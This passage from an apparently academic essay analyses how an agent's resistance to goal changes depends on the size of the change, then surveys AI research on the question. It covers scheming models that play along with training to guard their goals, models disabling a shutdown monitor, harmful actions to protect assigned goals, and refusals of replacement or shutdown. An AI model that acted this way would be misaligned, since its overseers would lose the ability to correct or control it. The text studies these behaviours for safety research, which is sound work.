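| $0.25r^2$, plus 0.02 if $r > 0$ | 0 | 0.42 |
| $0.1r$ | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, cost is proportional to effort, so the agent makes full effort when the loss exceeds 0.1 and none when it is smaller.

Resistance can jump even without a fixed cost if the loss jumps. For the charity that gives everything to whichever of two causes it weights more heavily, the loss jumps from 0 to 0.8 as medicine's weight falls below one half. With $k$ at 0.5, the charity's effort to resist therefore jumps from 0 to 1.

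Graded resistance also requires resisting to be difficult. If $k$ were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the agent would resist Change A with full effort too. An agent powerful enough to block changes easily might block nearly all of them, including small refinements, even if it cares about its goal no more than a weaker agent does.

The old goal's vagueness makes the best level of effort vague too. Without the fixed cost, that level ranges across the admissible sharpenings from 0 to 0.11 for Change A and from 0.14 to 1 for Change B. With the fixed cost, accepting Change A is best under every sharpening, but resisting Change B is best under only some. The agent has to weight the sharpenings and average the losses, or decide in some other way.

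### Splitting a change

Someone who expects resistance can make the change gradually. Suppose a charity has two equally weighted causes and logarithmic utility, and a new board wants weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Making the change at once lowers utility under the old weights by 0.511. With $k$ at 0.5 and no fixed cost, the agent resists with full effort and the change is certain to fail.

The board could instead make the change in four equal steps. If the agent judges each step alone, by the goal it holds just before that step, its expected losses add up to only 0.116.

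| New weights | Loss by the goal just before | Loss so far by the original goal | Effort, judging each step alone | Effort, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.223 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.511 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If blocking any step ends the series, the board completes all four steps 79 per cent of the time. With the fixed cost of 0.02, no step is worth resisting and the board always succeeds. Smaller steps also help the board, because doubling the number of steps roughly halves the total. Forty steps would reduce it to about 0.011.

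A far-sighted agent judges the first step by where the series leads, so it would not be misled. The table's last column assumes that the agent knows the board's plan and considers both how likely its own later resistance is to succeed and the effort it would take. Its effort against the first step is 0.54 instead of 0.04, and the board completes the series only 16 per cent of the time.

But the board still does better this way than by making the whole change at once, which never works. The agent leaves some of the resistance to its later selves, who care less about the original goal. Foresight would also help the agent less if the board hid its plan. If the board had no plan and revised the budget every year, the agent would have nothing definite to foresee.

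### Is the degree of sameness idle?

None of these calculations uses the degree of sameness. Measured from the central weights, the degree of sameness after Change B is 0.905 under one of the earlier conversions and 0.525 under another, but the agent's effort is 0.42 either way. An expected-utility agent can decide how much to resist without using degrees of sameness, because it needs only the loss and what it would give up to prevent it.

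Other agents may care about sameness itself. A founder might want the charity to carry on her project, and value its later success less the further its goal moves from hers. Someone who accepts Parfit's view that connectedness matters in survival might care about a future self in a similar way. Suppose such an agent loses $v(1-S)$ from a change, where $S$ is the degree of sameness and $v$ is the value of keeping the goal fully the same. If $v$ and $k$ are both 0.5, the best level of effort is $1-S$.

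The conversion now affects behavior. With $S_1 = 1 - d$, the agent's effort is 0.05 against Change A and about 0.1 against Change B. With $S_5$, which falls five times as fast, the efforts are 0.25 and 0.475. If the agent uses $S_5$ but measures distance from the whole set of old sharpenings, it accepts Change A completely and resists Change B with an effort of 0.225. An agent that measures distance from the central weights resists Change B less than twice as hard as Change A, while the agent that cares only about outcomes resists Change B about 39 times as hard as Change A.

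The critic can answer that $v(1-S)$ is just a loss under a richer utility function. That is true, but calculating it requires first deciding the degree to which the goal is the same, so sameness helps determine this agent's loss.

Outside judges need it for a different reason: the size of a loss doesn't show how much a charity's goals have changed. If the charity that gives everything to one cause lowers medicine's weight from 0.9 to 0.51, there is no loss by the standard of its old goal, but a donor who thought it was firmly committed to medicine would want to know. A careless director who keeps the logarithmic charity's weights unchanged but wastes half its money causes a loss of 0.69, more than three times the loss from Change B. A court should find that she hasn't abandoned the charity's purpose, although it might dismiss her for incompetence.

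### How much drift a goal-guarding model could accept

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers an AI model that wants something beyond its current training episode and knows that training may change its goals. The model might pursue high reward in the hope that its goals will survive until it has more power. This is worthwhile only if the goals that survive are close enough to its present ones that it would want a model with those goals to have power.

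The extreme hypothesis is that the model's goals stop changing altogether once it starts playing along. Carlsmith doubts this and imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts her brain whenever she stacks better or worse than expected. Stacking well may not protect her altruism. The machine would need to improve only her skill if skill and motivation were separate, but they may not be, and she could come to love good brickwork and feel disgust at bad.

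A looser hypothesis allows some drift. The drift might not matter to the model at all, just as people are fairly indifferent to small changes in their values from reading books or making friends. Or it might make the strategy less valuable but not worthless. In Carlsmith's example, training turns an agent that wants paperclips into one that wants blue paperclips. The new agent spends some resources on paint, but it still makes paperclips. If paint uses a twentieth of the resources, the new agent makes about a twentieth fewer paperclips, so the original agent still has a strong reason to help it.

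Carlsmith finds some tolerance plausible, since an agent unwilling to empower slightly different successors would achieve little in a world that keeps altering its goals. But this depends on how far the goals drift. If the altruist ends up caring only about bricks, the money does her original cause no good. By contrast, an animal-rights activist who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause might become less sensitive to the animals around her and still donate the money. Carlsmith is unsure which outcome is more typical, but suspects that changes will be large when training pushes hard for the highest possible reward.

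Playing along might not limit the drift at all. If an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both seek high reward to gain power later, training would not favour one over the other. The content of the goal could then "float around", as Carlsmith puts it. Carlsmith guesses that if the paperclip agent knew training would make it want staples, it would not bother to play along.

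The effort model needs an adjustment because resistance may only replace one change with another. It should use the difference between the losses with and without resistance. Carlsmith's altruist, trapped in the desert, might stack bricks as well as she can, even if she expects this to change her a lot, because the machine would change her more if she tried to escape and failed.

A model might also try to arrange its own thinking so that it performs badly whenever its goal changes, which would make training less likely to change the goal. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard, at least for models that are not wildly superhuman. Training works through tiny adjustments, so the model's performance would probably have to fall at even a tiny change in its goal. If performance fell only after the goal was half gone, the first small changes would be no less likely.

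### Removing the incentive at any distance

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* tries to remove the incentive to resist, whatever the size of the change. It assumes that developers send updates through designated channels and that the agent can refuse them at no cost. Since refusing is free, the agent has no reason to pay for any other way of blocking updates. The transformation then replaces the original goal $G$ with a reward for each action:

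$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{I}(i=1).$$

Here $a_0$ means taking action $a$ while refusing updates, and $a_1$ means taking it while accepting them. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total reward expected under $G$ if the agent refuses updates during this action and then continues to pursue $G$. The agent gets this amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses, before acting, and gives no weight to anything later.

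In one of Hudson's examples, a robot heading for a target has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If developers punish refusals, the robot detours to a button that disables the requests, and if they reward shutdown, it triggers requests on purpose. Under the transformed goal, the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

The bonus does not depend on the content of the update, so an agent of this kind would accept Change A, Change B and an instruction to spend everything on opera equally readily. Splitting a change would gain the board nothing. Hudson proves that the transformation works for every "basic" goal, meaning one that does not value having any particular goal for its own sake. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on which goal it has, an agent with the transformed goal also achieves just as much as one with the original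 until the first update request. The theorem does not cover an agent that cares about sameness for its own sake, because that agent's goal is not basic.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 per cent of the time when their stated goal was to pass the tests, and 1 per cent of the time when it was the transformed version of that goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about nine cases out of ten, as expected, because the transformation preserves the original goal's other incentives. The experiment set goals only through the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on such a goal would produce.

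Accepting every authorized change has its own risks. Hudson notes that an agent may do serious damage before anyone sends an update, and that whoever controls the update channel could redirect the agent toward private interests. The charity's protection against bad changes would depend entirely on the rules for who may revise the budget.

### Limiting the pace of change

Goertzel's (2024) proposals leave the agent with some resistance to changing its goals. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* considers AI systems that rewrite themselves, including their goals. A metagoal is a goal about how the other goals may change. It can aim for goal stability, where the top-level goals stay roughly fixed, or moderated goal evolution, where they can change only at a modest pace.

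The mathematics of goal stability uses contraction mappings. A process $F$ is a contraction if there is a number $c$ below 1 such that, for any $x$ and $y$,

$$d(F(x),F(y)) \le c\,d(x,y).$$

Applying $F$ repeatedly then leads to the same fixed point from any starting point. Goertzel models a self-modifying system as a probability distribution over its possible states and looks for metagoals that make its self-modification behave this way on average. Some versions for moderated evolution use Schauder's theorem instead. It guarantees a fixed point under different conditions but gives no general method for finding it, so these versions rely on approximations. Goertzel says the proofs are only sketches.

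A limit on pace doesn't limit the total change, so it would not stop the charity that drifts toward clean water a little every year. In some versions, the measure of how gradual a change is can itself change gradually, which makes the total even harder to control.

Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* treats this problem as value drift "by a thousand cuts". In Goertzel's sense, a system possesses a goal if its normal operation restores the goal after damage. If someone deletes the written statement of the goal, the system rebuilds it from memories, habits and links to action. Goertzel assumes that damage moves the system away from its goal only in proportion to the size of the damage, with "no cliff" where a small injury has an enormous effect. The paper proposes to test this continuity assumption by damaging copies of a system and timing their recovery.

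Drift stays limited if repair between changes undoes more than the next change adds. In a simple model, each change moves the goal at most $b$ further from the original, and repair then multiplies the distance by $c$, where $c$ is below 1. The distance never exceeds $b/(1-c)$. If $b$ is 0.02 and $c$ is 0.8, the goal stays within 0.1 of the original however many changes there are. Without repair, five changes in the same direction could take it that far.

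Such a system resists by correcting its course, without calculating a loss. The correction grows with the distance, so if the distance counts every dollar equally, the system resists a cut to medicine spending as strongly as an equal cut to water spending, even though the cut to water is worse by the standard of the old goal.

It could also resist changes that people want to make. Hudson's agent accepts an authorized deletion of its goal, while a system that fully possesses its goal may rebuild what its developers deleted. Goertzel wants a checkpoint to vet deliberate changes and allow them when the repair process is healthy, so the goal is not meant to be permanent. But if the original goal was a mistake, the developers would also have to change the memories and habits from which the system could rebuild it.

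## What tests on language models show

An experimenter could test whether a language model's resistance to changes in its values comes in degrees by proposing a series of changes, each further from its present values than the last, while keeping everything else the same. Resistance is graded if it rises steadily with distance, and has a threshold if it stays flat and then jumps.

### What a direct test needs

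A larger change to a goal usually causes a larger loss by the old goal's standard, so testing a model with increasingly large changes cannot show whether it responds to the distance between the goals or to the loss. The budget example shows how to separate the two. Suppose the old goal has exact weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the logarithmic utility function from earlier.

| Proposed change | Distance | Loss to the old goal |
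|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the budget from medicine to schooling | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 5 per cent from water to medicine | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| 9.6 per cent from medicine to schooling | 0.096 | 0.021 |

An agent that cares only about outcomes would resist the cut to water as hard as the larger shift to schooling. An agent that cares only about how similar its new goal is to its old one would resist the two 5 per cent changes equally and the larger shift more.

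The cost of resisting must also stay fixed, because the effort model predicts less resistance when resisting costs more, whatever the distance.

Most experiments ask a model to approve or decline a change and report how often it declines. Averaging these answers can make an abrupt switch look gradual. Suppose an experimenter words the same question in ten ways, and the model's threshold is at a distance of 0.01 for the first wording, 0.02 for the second and so on up to 0.10. The model switches abruptly on every wording, but its average refusal rate across all ten rises evenly with distance. The experimenter should therefore plot each wording and each model separately, or ask for a response that comes in degrees, such as how much of the budget the model would give up to keep its weights.

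### The size of a reversed preference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, come closest to relating resistance to the size of a change. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

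$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The further apart the means are, the more reliably the model chooses the better outcome.

To study attitudes to value change, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes in which a model preferred $o_1$ to $o_2$ and described a future in which it preferred $o_2$ to $o_1$. They defined the severity of this reversal as the difference in utility, $|U(o_1) - U(o_2)|$. They then added the reversals to the list of outcomes, fitted the utilities again and calculated the correlation between each reversal's severity and its utility. A negative correlation means that severe reversals tend to have lower utility for the model than mild ones. The correlation was lower in larger models, which means that they disfavored severe reversals more. The researchers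 add that this does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Severity describes the reversal of a single pair of outcomes, so it doesn't measure the distance between value systems. A ranking of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. The most severe reversal puts the best outcome below the worst. This happens if the best outcome drops to last place and the others keep their order, but only 499 pairs change, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Turning the whole ranking upside down changes every pair, but a test that asked only about two neighboring outcomes would show a mild reversal.

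Severity is much closer to the loss. If the model later has to choose between the two outcomes, its new preference makes it pick $o_2$, which is worse by exactly $U(o_1) - U(o_2)$ under its old utilities. The result therefore fits the view that agents object to a change because of what they would lose by the standard of their old goals, but it gives little evidence about whether they object to distance itself.

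The correlation also doesn't show that the aversion is graded. Suppose a model shows equal aversion to every reversal above the middle of the severity scale and none to any below it. If the severities are spread evenly, the correlation is −0.87, even though the aversion is all-or-nothing.

The trend with size may arise partly because larger models give more consistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues find that smaller models have less consistent preferences, and random error in the utilities pulls any correlation toward zero. Models may also rate a reversal low because it describes a worse system, just as a person would think badly of anyone who came to prefer famine to a good harvest. Asking each model about the same reversal in an unrelated system would help separate this judgment from attachment to its own values.

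### Preferences that do not work as incentives

No later study appears to have replicated the correlation between severity and utility. But Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the fitted utilities in seven models. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred.

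The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the piece won a competition. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that produced a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance.

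The models could do better. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, their pieces won 76.8 per cent of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected their writing, since pieces written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with pieces written for no cause.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a dislike of value reversals as resistance. Resistance is how much a model will give up to prevent a change, and a model gives up nothing by choosing "A" over "B". It could rate a severe reversal very low and make no effort to avoid it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions, which is evidence that the utilities extend beyond paired choices. But those questions also test choice rather than effort. Zhou and Ackerman offered outcomes such as saved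 lives and new policies, but not protection of the model's own values, so a model might still work to prevent a change in its values.

### Importance and the cost of resisting

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is given a goal that it can keep only by doing harm. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms range from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

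For each of the 252 combinations, Jaipersaud and Creager measured how strongly the model leaned toward doing the harm. Their measure, $D$, is the difference between the scores the model assigns to its two possible answers, before it turns them into probabilities. Positive values favor harm. Separately, they asked the model which of two losses was worse and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to place each goal on a scale of importance $G$ and each harm on a scale of severity $H$. They then tested the rule

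$$D \approx \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H.$$

The rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in combinations that Jaipersaud and Creager had left out of the fitting. Importance alone explained 23 per cent and severity alone 30 per cent. Letting the effect of importance depend on the harm raised the figure only to 59 per cent, so a more important goal pushes the model toward harm by about the same amount whichever harm is involved. When they instead gave every goal and harm its own effect, the sum of the two effects explained 81 per cent, so the importance and severity scales leave out a good deal about particular goals and harms.

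This resembles the effort model, with the goal's importance as the loss and the harm's severity as the cost. Distance does not vary, however, because a model that refuses to do the harm always loses the goal. Only one of the goals concerns the model's values. That goal is to prevent retraining from modifying its "current harmlessness preferences", and how much the retraining would change them is not specified. It scored near the middle of the importance scale.

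Other studies find that resistance depends on which value is targeted or on the direction of the change. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) invited models to criticize values, and described some values as open to redirection but self-direction, security, benevolence and universalism as "comparatively protected".

*STR* (2026) sorts its test items by whether the proposed change would make a model less helpful, honest and harmless, more so, or neither. An unmodified Gemma-3-4B scored 54 per cent on the first group and over 90 per cent on the other two. These groups show the direction of a change but not its size, so a change for the worse could be tiny or enormous.

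### Smooth leanings and abrupt choices

Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment also shows how a gradual quantity, $D$, can produce nearly all-or-nothing behavior. The probability that the model chooses harm is $1/(1+e^{-D})$, which rises from 5 to 95 per cent as $D$ goes from −3 to 3 and hardly changes outside that range. In a test where the model chose an answer and then acted on it, it almost never acted harmfully in 62 of the 252 combinations and almost always did in 135. An experimenter who saw only the actions could easily conclude that the model had a threshold.

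The way a conflict is presented also strongly affects the model's choice. When Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, $D$ became roughly $1.10D - 7.53$. A 99.9 per cent chance of harm under the brief prompt would therefore fall to about 52 per cent. With the same scenarios, the model chose harm in 48 per cent of its answers when it described its next action in words, and in 74 per cent when it had to call a software tool. The rate fell to 3 per cent when it had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, mostly because the model never reached a decision. A direct test would have to present every change in the same way, because differences in presentation could otherwise hide any effect of distance.

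Experiments on goal drift, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal over time, measure behavior on a finer scale. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The models then received emails and news articles promoting the other goal. One drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

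When the instructions simply stated the assigned goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Arike and colleagues report that, with the same two competing goals, drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models kept almost perfectly to the profit goal under the same kind of pressure. They also tested what happens when the assigned goal changes. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its instructions to demand lower emissions and watched it for 10 more. They counted it as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8. They chose this either-or measure because mixtures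 of the two goals were "exceedingly rare". GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not.

Because mixtures are rare, it is risky to read the earlier scores as evidence of partly changed goals. Arike and colleagues add up investments over a whole run and average over 20 runs, so a score of 0.5 could come from an agent that always splits its money, one that switches halfway through, or a group in which half the agents switch completely. In a different test, Menon and colleagues found that some agents had middling scores because they put all their new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Those mixed portfolios reflected an unfinished switch rather than an attempt to compromise.

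But all-or-nothing investing doesn't show that the agent's goal changes all at once. The simulation makes the profit and emissions goals mutually exclusive, and the instructions tell the agent to devote itself entirely to one of them. Like the charity that gives everything to its most heavily weighted cause, an agent could gradually shift the weights it gives the two goals and still move all its money in one step. A better task would reward dividing the money, so that a partial change in the weights could show up as a partial change in spending.

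An agent's failure to switch goals is also ambiguous evidence of resistance, because the agent may have overlooked the change. According to Menon and colleagues, the agents that kept pursuing profits either didn't notice the new instructions or chose to disregard them in light of what had gone before.

### Replacing an objective, a preference or a whole system

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked models whether they would accept changes to themselves. They first trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other versions learned that they were a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The statements contained no wishes and no instructions to protect anything.

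An operator then proposed to replace or end one of these things and left the decision to the model. Models that identified with the thing at stake refused more often than the untrained versions:

| What the model identifies with | Increase in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Running process | 52 |
| Weights | 45 |
| Model family | 27 |
| Preferences | 24 |
| Goal | 8 |

In most cases, these models became more willing to accept changes to the other things, so the training changed what they resisted without making them more defensive in general.

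The small increase for goals is uncertain because one of the five untrained models, which serve as the baseline, reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 answers about replacing its goal. The result also depended on how the models were asked. When Hao and Ho had the models choose what to carry over to a second system, those that identified with their goal ranked it first 46 percentage points more often than the untrained versions.

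These results don't show how refusal varies with the distance between the old and new objectives. In the proposal, the operator would replace the objective with "a different objective", with no further detail, which could mean a slightly different budget or a plan to spend everything on opera. The training also taught these models that a system with a replaced objective is a different individual, so they already had an all-or-nothing standard before the test began.

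In another of Hao and Ho's tests, the operator proposed to shut the model down and hand its work to either an identical system or an unrelated one. Models that identified with their preferences accepted the identical replacement 84 per cent of the time and the unrelated one 13 per cent. For models that identified with their goal, the figures were 95 and 52 per cent. The two replacements are roughly the ends of a scale, and the test included nothing in between, so resistance could rise steadily along the scale or jump at any point. The unrelated system also had different weights, memories and tools, and the test can't separate their effects from that of different values.

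Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, plotted models' resistance to replacement against the performance gap between the old and new systems, which varied continuously. They told each model that it was the system in use and that a proposed replacement scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. They then showed the model the same figures but told it that it was the replacement. A model counted as biased if it recommended keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second. Thirteen of 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. The bias weakened as the performance gap grew.

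A direct test needs a graph like this one, but with the distance between the two systems' values on the horizontal axis instead of the gap in their performance. The performance gap measures what users would lose if the old system resisted replacement and stayed in use. Two systems could perform very differently and have the same values. Some of the reluctance to switch at small gaps may also be ordinary caution, since models that judged the choice as outsiders often kept the old system too.

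Describing the replacement as a "finetuned version" of the old system lowered the bias. In the version of Qwen3-30B that answers without extended reasoning, the bias fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent, well beyond the usual variation between runs. In the reasoning version it fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but the standard deviation between runs was 14.9 points, so the evidence is weaker. Telling the models to accept replacement reduced the bias more, by 44.5 and 30 points.

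A finetuned version of a model is its successor, but further training might leave the model's values almost untouched or change them completely. The result suggests that where a new system comes from affects resistance, but it leaves open whether resistance also depends on how far the new system's values are from the old ones.

### Building the missing test

None of these experiments varied the distance between a model's current and proposed values while keeping the loss and the downsides of resistance fixed. But they contain most of what such an experiment would need.

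*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses seven versions of a statement, ordered from worst to best, to test whether preferences are consistent. An experimenter could write a similar series of changes to a goal. Hao and Ho's proposal could then specify exact new weights instead of "a different objective". To measure how strongly a model resists each change, the experimenter could offer it Jaipersaud and Creager's harms as ways to block the change and record the most severe one it would accept. This would give a graded measure of resistance even though each answer is yes or no.

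The test would need many answers. Hao and Ho collected 64 for each model and proposed change. When the true refusal rate is 50 per cent, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish neighboring steps whose rates differ by 5 points.

It is also hard to give a model a goal that is both exact and its own. Stating the weight of each value in the instructions fixes the distances between goals, but the model may only be following instructions, including any instruction to accept a new goal. Training the model to weigh values this way avoids that problem, but the experimenter then has to estimate the weights from its choices. One solution is to train several copies of a model on different budgets, measure the distances between them from how each copy spends money, and ask each whether it would accept another copy's value weights in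 place of its own.

A version of the experiment with a vague goal could test whether refinement has a special effect. The experimenter would train a model on many budgets within the admissible ranges, then propose a water weight of 0.051, just inside its range, and one of 0.049, just outside it. The two proposals are about equally far from the central weights and involve about the same loss by the standard of those weights. If the model consistently accepted the first and resisted the second, the most likely reason would be the boundary between refining the goal and replacing it.
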